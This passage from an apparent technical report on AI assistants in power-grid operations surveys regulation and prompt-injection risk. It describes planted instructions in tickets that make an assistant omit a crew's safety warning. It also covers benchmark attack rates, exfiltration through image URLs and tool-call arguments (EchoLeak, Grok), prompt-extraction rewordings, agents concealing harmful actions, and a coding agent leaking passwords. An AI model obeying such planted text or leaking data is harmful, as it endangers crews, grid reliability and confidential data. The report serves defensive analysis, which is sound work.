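The strongest statement in the guidance is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. CISA's reason is that models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false answers. By safety it means protecting people and property from physical harm. In the example, deciding that a line is isolated and that a crew can touch it is a safety decision. Under this advice, the assistant may draft the steps if an engineer checks them. If the engineer approves every draft without reading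 it, the model is in practice making the decision, even if the procedure assigns it to the engineer.

CISA recommends limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved, and putting an advisory tool's recommendations through the existing change process. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary software accounts. If the example assistant worked under an engineer's login, investigators couldn't tell whether the engineer or the assistant had requested a study.

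CISA wants operators to set performance and safety thresholds at which they fall back to conventional automation or manual work. It also wants them to add the ways an AI system can fail, and how to bypass it, to their safety and incident procedures. CISA warns that staff may lose the skills they would need to work manually.

CISA advises operators to avoid giving sensitive information to AI models where possible, especially models hosted by outside companies. It says operators should know where their training data is stored and whether a foreign government could compel the supplier to act against the operator's interests. CISA also wants suppliers to disclose signs that a product can give improper advice. An operator could require this disclosure by contract, which would cover part of what CIP-013 leaves out.

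### Europe and Britain

The EU AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties for tools already in use apply to "high-risk" systems. Mylonas and colleagues note that these include safety components used in managing and operating electricity supply. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, and excludes those used only for cybersecurity. A tool doesn't become high-risk merely because a grid operator uses it. The example assistant probably isn't a safety component while it only drafts requests for review. An AI system that checks the drafts for steps that could injure a crew is more likely to qualify, even though its purpose is to make the process safer.

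The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, logging and protection against attack. The required protections include measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which seem to cover prompt injection, though the Act doesn't use the term. It doesn't name denial of service either, but it requires robustness, which may include backup plans. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to electricity tools from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. An operator needs to check the amended text for the date now in force.

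The EU's network code on cybersecurity, adopted in 2024, is also binding. It covers companies that authorities identify as important to cross-border electricity flows, and it requires risk assessments, security controls and checks on suppliers. These duties depend on the company's importance to the grid, so they can cover an AI tool that is not high-risk under the AI Act. The code has no specific rules for prompt injection or model overload.

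In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It describes good practice in areas such as governance, risk and staff competence, but creates no new legal duties. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 set binding cybersecurity duties for larger energy companies. They require companies to take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risk, and have no separate rules for AI. A company would have to justify its protections against planted text or overload under that general duty.

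### Whether the existing rules are enough

One argument for keeping the present approach is that the 15-minute test is based on consequences, so a tool that can quickly harm the grid comes under CIP whether it contains a language model or a simple timer. FERC staff were also able to examine AI tools under requirements written for other software. Ampyx Cyber argues that utilities already have the people and change processes they need to govern agents, though it acknowledges that vendor updates can bypass those processes. Another argument is that standards take a long time to write and bring into force. NERC submitted the virtualization changes in July 2024, and they won't be mandatory until 2028. Detailed rules on today's prompt injection defences could be obsolete by the time they became mandatory.

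Critics say CIP does not fit the technology. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, argues that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure that a problem in one is permanently fixed. It concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the BES, and that CIP-004 should never treat agents as vetted employees. The International Society of Automation (2025) has proposed "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control.

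The point about fixing models is serious, because CIP's patching rules are written for flaws that a supplier can usually repair, and nobody has a patch that ends prompt injection. But the conclusion about control doesn't follow from that point alone. An operator can audit the software around a model, including the list of actions it allows, even if the model remains opaque. A ban that extended to monitoring could also rule out an alarm summariser whose failure would inconvenience operators for only a few minutes.

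The larger gap is in tools that only give advice. An agent that can open breakers already falls under the test and, at an important control centre, CIP's most demanding requirements. Tools like CAISO's outage assistant are closer to what operators run, and many may fall outside the test because their errors take hours or days to have an effect. A wrong outage plan can still endanger a crew or leave the grid short of a line. NERC has begun a wider review of its standards, but the finding that Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* highlights concerns the growing importance of low-impact systems, a different problem.

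An operator can close most of this gap without waiting for NERC. It can voluntarily apply the access, logging and change rules for a medium-impact system to an advisory tool, and test the model's answers after every update. This takes staff time and may delay useful new features, so it makes most sense for tools whose advice affects switching, crew safety or emergency response.

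## How planted text changes what the tool reports or does

A tool that only gives advice can still lead an engineer to approve a dangerous outage, whether or not the CIP standards cover the tool. Following one planted ticket through the example assistant shows how.

### One planted ticket, step by step

Suppose two parallel lines supply a town and one is out of service for repairs. A field crew has filed a ticket warning that the other line must stay in service until Friday. An attacker with a contractor's stolen portal login wants the operator to switch that line off on Thursday.

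The attacker files a request for routine work on the second line. In the comments field, they add an instruction for the assistant to treat the crew's warning as withdrawn, worded like a planning note. A second login check, such as a code sent to the contractor's phone, could stop the attacker here, and so could a form that offers fixed choices instead of a comments field. An engineer who opened the ticket would see an odd comment, but the engineers use the assistant partly to avoid opening every ticket.

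On Wednesday an engineer asks the assistant to prepare the next day's outages, and the software retrieves the matching tickets. At this point the engineer sees at most a list of ticket numbers. The planted text does nothing unless its ticket is among those retrieved. The operator could limit retrieval to tickets that match an existing work order, since the attacker may not be able to create a work order.

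Whether planted text works also depends on when the agent reads it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini tasks that needed three tool calls, and planted text in one result at a time. In 20 trials per position, the attack succeeded 60% of the time in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and never in the fourth. The rate fell because the agent usually finished its task before it reached the later text, not because it resisted better. The example operator's assistant reads the tickets first, so text planted in them would be in the position where the attack succeeded most often. The same attacks never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because it called fewer tools and partly because it ignored the planted text it did read.

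Next, the software adds the tickets to the model's input, along with the developer's instructions and the engineer's question. The crew's warning and the attacker's note are now parts of one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the tickets as untrusted, which helps but doesn't reliably prevent the attack. They could also pass tickets through a separate reader that fills in a form, as the example operator does with vendor bulletins. However, the form might leave out the details that make a crew's warning useful. The engineer's screen doesn't change at this stage.

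If the model follows the note, its summary may omit the warning or say that the crew withdrew it. The assistant could also run the power-flow study as if the first line were back in service, find no overloads, and draft a request to open the second. An action gate, which is software outside the model that approves or rejects each action, could compare that draft with the outage schedule and reject it. The gate can't check a prose summary this way, although simple software could list any retrieved ticket that the summary doesn't mention. The log of tool calls would record the false starting conditions, but someone would have to read the log to find them.

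The engineer sees a clear summary, a study without overloads and a draft in the usual format. They could still catch the problem by checking the outage schedule or rerunning the study from the current state estimate. If they approve the draft, it goes to the control room, where an operator can see on the SCADA display that the first line is out and should refuse to open the second. The town loses power only if the attack gets past both people as well as the model.

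### An early experiment with sorting messages

Li and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on how often models obey planted text in a power-sector task. They asked five models whether each of 423 short messages described an incident at a renewable energy facility. The messages, such as a report that a turbine blade had fallen on a worker, came from a set that earlier researchers had gathered from public news sources. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3) date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are not a guide to current products. Without an attack, the models were right 89% to 94% of the time, compared with 88.5% for a classifier that the earlier researchers had trained for this task.

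Li and colleagues then added a short instruction to the end of every message. One version told the model to answer yes, another told it to answer no, and a third told it to reverse its answer. GPT-4 had the best accuracy without an attack, and its results changed as follows:

| Goal of the planted text | Accuracy | Recall (share of real incidents found) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.8% | 93.1% |
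| Always answer yes | 48.9% | 100% |
| Always answer no | 52.2% | 0% |
| Reverse the answer | 43.4% | 91.1% |

Under this attack, all five models had a recall of zero and an accuracy of 52.2%, which means they answered no every time. That answer was correct for about 221 of the 423 messages. The other 202 or so were the incidents that the tool existed to find, and the models missed all of them, so the accuracy misleadingly makes the tool look as though it was still half working.

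The reversal attack appears to have made GPT-4 label almost every message as an incident, rather than reverse its answers. GPT-4 still found 91% of the incidents, and its precision of 45.4% (the share of messages it labelled as incidents that really were) implies that it also labelled practically all the messages that weren't incidents as incidents. If it had reversed its answers, its accuracy would have dropped to about 6%. Staff would probably notice a flood of false reports sooner than they would notice that reports had stopped.

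The attack took little effort, since Li and colleagues used one fixed wording for each goal across all messages and models. But they made the test easy for the attacker by putting the instruction at the very end of the input and not warning the models about planted text. The paper's second experiment, in which users extracted data from an assistant, concerns leaks, so the next section covers it.

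### Agents that help run computer networks

The recent test closest to grid operations is *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that help run computer networks. Network staff, like those in a grid control room, read tickets, alerts, logs and written procedures, and need approval before they change equipment.

In each scenario, the agent receives a task from an operator and a document with evidence about the task, then chooses one of six simulated tools. Four of these look up information, one opens a ticket and one changes the configuration of a device. The documents in 80 of the 130 scenarios also contain planted text. Running these on three models gave 240 attacks. Without defences, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the attacks but in fewer than 2% of the ordinary scenarios, so the planted text was responsible.

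Half of the attacks were crude orders to ignore policy or skip approval, and these worked 67.5% of the time. The other half falsely claimed authority, for example by citing a manager's approval, an emergency or urgent vendor advice, and these worked 97.5% of the time. The difference is a concern for grid operators because their tickets are full of genuine approvals, emergencies and vendor advice.

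Shayoni and colleagues also tried defences that change only what the model reads. One added a warning to its instructions, and another marked the document as untrusted. The share of attacks that still led to an unsafe action depended heavily on the model:

| Model | No defence | Warning in the instructions | Document marked as untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 63.8% | 48.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
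| Mistral-7B | 92.5% | 9.0% | 5.0% |

The warning could appear to nearly solve the problem in a utility's tests on Llama, but nearly two thirds of the attacks could work if the supplier then switched to Qwen, even with the utility's instructions unchanged. The warning was also much weaker against attempts to look up the network's layout. All 12 of those attacks succeeded without a defence, and the warning stopped only one.

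No attack succeeded when an action gate compared each proposed change with a separate approval record. This result follows almost directly from the test's design, since the attackers could write a false approval in a ticket but couldn't alter the record. The test confirms that the gate worked as intended, but its protection depends heavily on attackers being unable to change the record.

The benchmark's scenarios end with the agent's first choice of tool, and Shayoni and colleagues did not measure misleading explanations or poor diagnoses. An agent could therefore score perfectly and still mislead an engineer. In the planted-ticket example, a summary that leaves out the crew's warning is enough to cause harm.

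### Success rates for newer models

The three models in NetInjectBench are small and, by late-2026 standards, old. Larger models follow planted text much less often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence, from a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it.

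One scenario closely resembles the planted ticket. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

About 3% of all attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2, an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run because its developer publishes its parameters. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.8%), which are the most similar to the example assistant, followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

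These rates would be higher if they included attacks that the model didn't conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to an agent that acts on its own, because an engineer who reads an honest report can't undo an outage that has already happened. The concealed attacks are more worrying for a tool whose drafts a person reviews.

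A success rate of 0.5% applies to a single attack attempt. It isn't the share of all tickets that will mislead the tool, since most tickets don't contain an attack. Attackers can also try again, and if every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.5%, this is about 63% after 200 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks resist almost everything an attacker tries. According to VentureBeat, in one test from Anthropic's system card of February 2026 (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth. Anthropic's extra safeguards only reduced the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

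Anthropic's models have since become much more resistant to prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with about 18% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate stayed close to zero after 100 attempts. The test used 19 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

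OpenAI's published figures are higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded between 2.9% and 3.8% of the time against three versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026. The two companies used different attacks and scenarios, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The contrast within OpenAI's own results is more useful to a grid operator. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, whereas indirect ones reached 3.8%. Vetted staff type the questions to a control-room assistant, but contractors and suppliers write much of what it reads, so the assistant is less protected against text from outsiders.

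Very low attack success rates also need some caution. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attacks in a fixed benchmark go out of date, and that adaptive attackers have beaten several defences with previously reported attack success rates of zero.

### What carries over to grid tools

None of these tests gave a current model grid tickets to work on, so their percentages are not estimates for a grid assistant. Hammadia and colleagues' test of assistants against NERC standards doesn't provide one either, because its attacker is an authorised user and its models are older.

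Rates on the grid could be lower or higher. The competitors could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for single-message attacks. A stranger who files a ticket knows much less, but a dishonest contractor may know the forms, procedures and line names, and can refine the text over several months. Grid documents also contain many legitimate instructions, which may make a planted one harder for a model to recognise.

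The choice of model probably makes the biggest difference. An operator that keeps grid data on its own premises will usually run an open-weight model, and these were generally easier to attack in the competition than the Claude and GPT models. The low rates in Anthropic's system cards don't apply to such an installation. An attacker can also download the same model and practise on it without leaving failed attempts in the operator's ticket system. Keeping data away from outside suppliers may still be the right decision despite these risks.

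Attacks also carry over from one model to another, though not equally in both directions. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81%, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. Practising on a weak model is therefore poor preparation for attacking a strong one, but an attacker who gets past a strong model has a good chance against most others. One template, which presented the session to the agent as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Keeping the name of its model secret is therefore unlikely to give an operator much protection.

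### Whether a trained operator would notice

Grid operators are experts with displays that don't depend on the assistant, so they would probably spot many attacks that fool a model. A draft to open a heavily loaded line for no good reason would look wrong to most of them. In NetInjectBench, the usual unsafe action was a configuration change without an approval record, and a reviewer who asked for the change number would have stopped it.

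Missing information is harder to notice. A summary that omits the crew's warning looks the same as one from a day when the crew had nothing to report. The engineer could find the omission by reading the original tickets, but the assistant is meant to save that time. Similarly, Dziemian and colleagues note that records of an agent's tool calls could in principle reveal an attack but are too long and complicated for most people to inspect. During an alarm flood, an operator has even less time to check a summary against its sources.

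People also tend to accept advice from a machine that is usually right, even when other information in front of them contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and found it among pilots and doctors long before language models existed. Expertise reduces some errors but doesn't remove the problem. Users have good reason to check a tool less after it has been correct for months, and a patient attacker can take advantage of that.

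*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far planted text can influence the person who receives an AI assistant's advice. A seller could write only the text attached to its own product, and couldn't change the facts about any product or see the user's private information. The planted text directed an assistant running on GPT-5 to favour the product, connect it with the user's needs and offer further help with it. The user then decided whether to accept. In the three test environments, the attack raised the share of users who chose the product by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points.

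The users in this experiment were language models playing people, and they made decisions about things such as shopping, travel and software. The figures don't predict how an experienced operator would behave, and a simulated user may be much easier to persuade. However, Wang and colleagues cite research with real people in which writing assistants that favoured one opinion shifted their users' views.

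The method is a bigger concern than the percentages because it can work without the assistant stating anything false. A contractor might want an outage on a date that suits its crews but leaves the grid with little spare capacity. Planted text could lead the assistant to search the network model for true points in favour of that date and give little space to the risks. An engineer who checked each statement would find it correct, and would have to ask which dates the assistant had not considered, and why, to catch the problem.

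In the planted-ticket example, the control-room operator is a better safeguard than the engineer, even if both are equally skilled. The engineer depends on the assistant's account of the tickets, while the operator can see the first line's status in SCADA. The operator loses that advantage if they also rely on the assistant to summarize what is in service.

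## How manipulated inputs make the tool leak grid data

The attacker in the planted-ticket example wanted the operator to switch off a line, and two people had a chance to refuse. An attacker who plants text to steal data may face no such check, because an assistant can send data out in a web request that no engineer reviews.

### Which data matter

| Data | What an attacker could learn or do |
|---|---|
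| Network model | Find the lines whose loss would overload the rest |
| Substation drawings and protection settings | Locate equipment and learn what fault makes a relay disconnect it |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Log in to other systems |
| Outage plans | Find the days when the grid has least to spare |
| Customer meter data | Tell when a home is empty or a factory has stopped |
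| Market-sensitive schedules | Trade on a power plant's outage before the market knows |

Some of these data reveal much more when combined. An outage plan lists the equipment that will be out of service, and a network model shows which further loss would then cause overloads. An assistant that reads both can identify that loss for an attacker in one sentence.

An AI tool can leak credentials without being attacked. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine review, so it read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share, and exposed live passwords.

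### Secrets in the model's instructions

The simplest way for the tool to leak data is to include it in an answer. Li and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, using the same five models as in their message-sorting test. They put a table of data in the instructions of a control-centre assistant and told the model to give users only summaries. The table came from a monthly US government survey and listed utilities, their states and how many meters of each of two kinds they had.

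The researchers first asked each model directly for all the data 100 times, with different rows each time. All five models refused every request. When the researchers reworded the request to ask for the model's setup in a format that programmers use, all five disclosed all the data in all 100 tests.

The first result alone would have been very misleading, because an attacker will try requests unlike the ones tested. If a model leaked 3% of the time, 100 independent tries would produce at least one leak about 95% of the time. A utility that saw none could reasonably conclude that the rate was below 3%, but only for requests like the ones it tested.

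These models are old, and newer ones probably resist more rewordings. The data were also public, so the experiment exposed no real secret. Keeping a secret in the prompt would still be a weak design with a better model, because only the model's compliance protects it. The operator can't inspect or guarantee that compliance the way it can check a file's access permissions.

A safer design keeps the table in a database and gives the model a function that returns only totals. Grid researchers already leave calculations to separate software, mainly for accuracy. In *GridMind* (2025), every number in an answer corresponds to a field in the stored output of a conventional solver. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) describes several other agent systems that leave numerical work to such tools. This design protects confidentiality only if the tools return only data the user is allowed to see, since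 the model can repeat whatever it receives.

Totals can also reveal individual values. If 12 homes used 9.4 kilowatt-hours in an hour and 11 of them used 8.1, the twelfth used 1.3. The function therefore needs a minimum group size and must reject pairs of requests that differ by only a few customers. These limits make it less useful to an engineer investigating a fault on a street with six houses.

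### Data in the arguments of a tool call

A tool call can leak data while the assistant's visible reply looks harmless, because many applications don't show users the call's arguments (the values the model fills in). Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave an agent a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to prepare a neutral product offer. The agent could see these details but had no permission to send them. The output form still had fields for them, and in most sessions a memo of the kind an attacker could plant claimed they were required.

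The researchers ran 24 sessions on each of five DeepSeek and Claude models and varied how firmly the instructions protected the details:

| Rule in the instructions | Sessions that leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details without authorisation | 14 of 30 |
| Same prohibition, tied to purpose and destination, and taking precedence over any memo | 8 of 30 |

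Half of the 120 sessions leaked at least one of the four details, and those sessions leaked an average of 3.25. Of the 90 sessions with a stated rule, 40 still leaked. The strictest wording prevented all leaks from both DeepSeek models, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often under the strictest rule as it did without one. The wording's effectiveness depended on the model, as in NetInjectBench.

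These rough figures come from one task with invented customers, and the researchers captured the tool calls before anything left their computer. A sixth of the sessions also had no memo, and the results by rule don't separate them from the rest, so the empty fields alone may have caused some of the leaks. On a grid form, the tool could likewise enter relay settings in an empty "site details" box without any attacker involved.

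A monitor that read only the agent's replies would have missed many of the leaks. The researchers searched the replies for language about making an exception and found none in those from the DeepSeek models, which leaked data in 26 sessions.

An attacker could use the same method on a grid operator by planting a vendor bulletin that lists the substation's location and protection settings as required in a warranty request. Dong and colleagues propose checking a tool call's arguments outside the model before the call runs. Their rule has the form allow(s, d, p, r, f), where s is the source of data item d, p is the task's purpose, r is the recipient and f is the field. The rule might allow a relay setting in a request to the operator's own study software but not in one to a manufacturer.

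In a small trial, the prototype blocked all 21 prohibited calls and let through the three permitted ones. It recognises only exact copies and conversions registered in advance, so a setting described in other words could get past it.

### Links and images fetched from outside

Researchers at Aim Security found that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker steal data by sending an employee one email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from published accounts. The employee didn't have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. The email's text made Copilot put sensitive details into the address of an image, and the details leaked when the chat window automatically fetched the image.

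The attack got past three protections. One filter checked for hostile instructions but missed the email because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague. Another filter removed outside links from answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and this service passed the data to the attacker. Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

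*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a similar relay attack on the enterprise version of Copilot. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which contained an instruction that Copilot carried out by searching the victim's mail. The browser then loaded an image through Bing, another approved domain, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. Copilot had a step that made such images harmless, but it ran after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image.

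Two cases from August 2026 used the assistant's ability to open web pages. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the first, in which one click on a link made Copilot read a connected mailbox and open a web address containing what it found. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) names the enterprise product as the one affected, but Varonis, which found the flaw, names Copilot Personal. The United Nations University (UNU) also says the enterprise version was unaffected. Varonis knows of no real attacks using the flaw.

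In the second case, the user didn't have to click a suspicious link. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a user asking Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarise an ordinary-looking web page. The page contained encrypted instructions that filters couldn't read, and Grok decrypted them with its code-running tool. It then opened a web address containing the user's name, approximate location and prompts from the conversation. Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, reported the flaw in June and could still reproduce it on August 19. On December 5, Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported three more methods, collectively called ReLeak.

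The Grok case is a good reason to control outgoing requests, since a filter can't check text it can't read. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion by matching defences to each step of EchoLeak. In their table, strict limits on addresses stop the automatic leak but marking outside text as untrusted doesn't, though elsewhere they write that separating outside text could have blocked the attack. The table is a reasoned guess, since they ran no experiments.

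A list of permitted addresses is probably the best single defence against this route, but both Microsoft 365 Copilot attacks got past such a list. An operator should leave out any site that fetches addresses supplied by others. Such sites are hard to exclude because large companies run many services under one domain, so listing complete addresses is safer than listing whole domains.

### Memory, logs and shared servers

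An assistant's memory can expose data from earlier sessions to an attacker. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that ChatGPT's instructions included information from the user's past chats. An attacker could therefore extract that information through a document that the user asked ChatGPT to summarise. In a control room, a manipulated bulletin that the assistant reads on Friday could make it leak relay settings that an engineer discussed with it on Monday.

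The Copilot flaw that Varonis found also let a web page write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory, where they remained after the user changed passwords. An operator that suspects a leak should therefore inspect and clear the assistant's memory as well as replace its credentials.

Logs create another copy of the data. Adversa AI recommends recording every tool call with its complete arguments, because investigators otherwise can't tell what data leaked. A grid assistant's logs will then contain parts of the network model, and often more people can read the logs than the model itself. The operator should restrict access to both equally and delete old log entries on a schedule, though early deletion could destroy evidence of a slow attack.

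Data can also leak between customers of the same supplier. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites a bug in a connector from Asana, a work-management software company, that exposed customers' information to other customers. A utility can ask its supplier for a separate database and separate encryption keys, usually at a higher price. The same separation makes sense within a group of companies if one runs power lines and another trades electricity.

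### Retrieval that ignores the user's access rights

Many assistants search an index, a copy of the operator's documents prepared for fast lookup. The software often builds the index with an account that can open everything. If it searches without checking who is asking, a contractor's question about a transformer may return protection settings that the contractor couldn't open directly. This leak can happen without planted text, and the contractor may not realise that the answer came from a restricted file.

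Errico and colleagues warn that connectors often have more authority than they need, and recommend tying access to each user. The software has to apply the user's permissions before any passage reaches the model. Telling the model to withhold restricted passages would recreate the weakness in the meter-data experiment. The software should also check current permissions, because an index may still hold outdated ones.

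Limiting the tool to its user's own permissions reduces the damage from a planted instruction but doesn't prevent theft. The enterprise Copilot attack took only data the victim could already read, and a senior grid planner can read nearly everything.

### Defences for the example assistant

The outage-planning assistant already has a plain-text display and can't open web links or reply to tickets. It still collects readings from the transformer maker's cloud, searches past tickets and queries the network model. These further changes would close or narrow the remaining routes:

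| Route | Change | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The full network model stays in the study software, which returns overloads and limits for a named outage | Engineers open the planning software for questions nobody anticipated |
| Secrets in the prompt | Ordinary software adds passwords after the model has written a tool call | The assistant can't diagnose a failed login |
| Tool-call arguments | Requests to suppliers have no free-text fields, and software checks every value | Staff write unusual requests themselves |
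| Outside addresses | The assistant's computer can reach only the transformer maker's service | Each new supplier needs a change to the list |
| Memory and logs | Each outage job starts with an empty memory, and few people can read the logs | Engineers repeat background information, and faults take longer to investigate |
| Retrieval | Searches use the engineer's own permissions | The assistant may miss a conflict recorded in a restricted ticket |

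The drawback in the last row affects safety. If a restricted ticket shows that a parallel line is out of service, an assistant without access to that ticket could draft a dangerous request. Ordinary software with full access could compare each draft with all planned outages and report only that a conflict exists and whom to call. This would reveal a little about the restricted ticket, but that would do much less harm than a bad switching order could do to a crew or a town.

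The permitted connection to the transformer maker can also leak data if the model chooses which transformers to ask about and in what order, because those choices can carry information. With 1,024 transformers, each request could convey up to 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024), enough for someone with access to the maker's servers to collect a short secret over time. Fetching every reading on a fixed schedule removes this channel but adds some traffic.

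### Local or cloud hosting

Li and colleagues say that language models for the grid should run in private or regulated clouds, where privacy policies protect the data, so they left leaks by the provider out of their study. Events in 2026 suggest that grid operators should take such leaks into account.

The industrial security company Dragos published a study in which the security researcher HD Moore and colleagues sent AI services about two million prompts from July to November, containing fake secrets such as cloud access keys. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each secret went to one provider in one prompt, so any attempt to use it showed where it had leaked. According to *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (KBY Technologies, 2026), attackers used secrets sent to three providers, in some cases despite settings that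 should have stopped providers from retaining the data. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that some providers selling through marketplaces had unauthorised access to customers' prompts.

These results are more worrying for a utility that buys through a marketplace than for one with a direct contract and a dedicated service. Either way, the utility should know every company that handles its text. A "no retention" setting alone is weak protection.

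A cloud tool may also send more data than its user expects. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Grok Build, a coding tool, uploaded much more of customers' code than its tasks needed. The company promised to delete all of it, but customers whose code contained passwords might still have to replace them. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that another supplier, Alibaba Cloud, sent AI agents prompts seeking local data as an anti-abuse measure, and that it will stop.

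Running the model on the operator's own computers removes the model provider as a leak route, but the other routes remain. A local assistant can still load an outside image or put a relay setting in a supplier's form. The open-weight models that operators can run locally also tend to follow planted text more often. The operator has to maintain a local system itself, whereas Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers with no action from customers. Cloud providers aren't always quick, though. Microsoft took about eight months to patch the flaw that Varonis reported, and xAI had not fixed Grok more than two months after Adversa AI's report.

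Local hosting with outgoing connections blocked seems the better choice for network models and protection settings, because the operator can enforce the block itself and could never undo a leak. An assistant that answers questions from published manuals has little to leak, so a stronger cloud model may be the better choice there. An operator without the staff to run its own AI model could use a dedicated cloud service and keep the network model in local study software. The provider would then see the outages engineers ask about and the resulting overloads, which are still sensitive, but not the whole network model.

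## How manipulated inputs make the tool slow or unavailable

Keeping the network model on a local server protects the data but doesn't keep the assistant working. A local server has limited hardware, and a cloud service has quotas and depends on an internet connection. An attacker who can't steal data may still be able to exploit these limits, sometimes through the same tickets and bulletins that can carry planted instructions.

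The symptoms depend on the cause:

| Cause | What staff see | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Many requests | Every answer is late | The number of requests jumps |
| A few requests that need very long answers or reasoning | Every answer is late | The number of requests is normal, but some use many times the usual tokens |
| Repeated tool calls | One job keeps running without finishing | Many calls to the same tool |
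| Content that triggers refusals | The assistant declines a routine job | Short answers and a low load |
| An exhausted budget or quota | Requests fail with an error, often until a fixed time | The provider rejects requests although its service is working |
| Loss of the cloud link | Every request fails | No replies from the provider |

The simplest attack is to send many requests. Someone with a portal login could file thousands of tickets for the assistant to read. CAISO's tool reportedly goes through 500 requests in under eight minutes, and at that speed 5,500 would take almost an hour and a half. But the portal can limit how many tickets each account may file, and staff would quickly notice a flood of them, though a few slow requests are harder to spot.

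### A worked example of capacity

Suppose the example assistant runs on a server with ten slots, so it can work on ten requests at once. It receives 24 requests a minute, and each takes 15 seconds. The share of capacity in use is λS/c, where λ is requests per second, S is the average time per request in seconds, and c is the number of slots. This gives 0.4 × 15 / 10, or 60%.

If one request in ten instead takes 150 seconds, the average time rises to 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 150 = 28.5 seconds, and demand reaches 114% of capacity. The server can finish only about 21 requests a minute while 24 arrive, so the queue grows without limit. After an hour, about 177 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than eight minutes to start. Staff who monitored only the number of incoming requests would see nothing unusual.

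If the server stops every request after 45 seconds, the average falls to 18 seconds and the load to 72%. However, the cut-off also stops legitimate work. An engineer's request to compare a dozen possible outage dates might need two minutes of computation, so it would fail every time. If the software automatically retries each stopped request twice, the request occupies a slot for 135 seconds in total, and the load rises to 108%.

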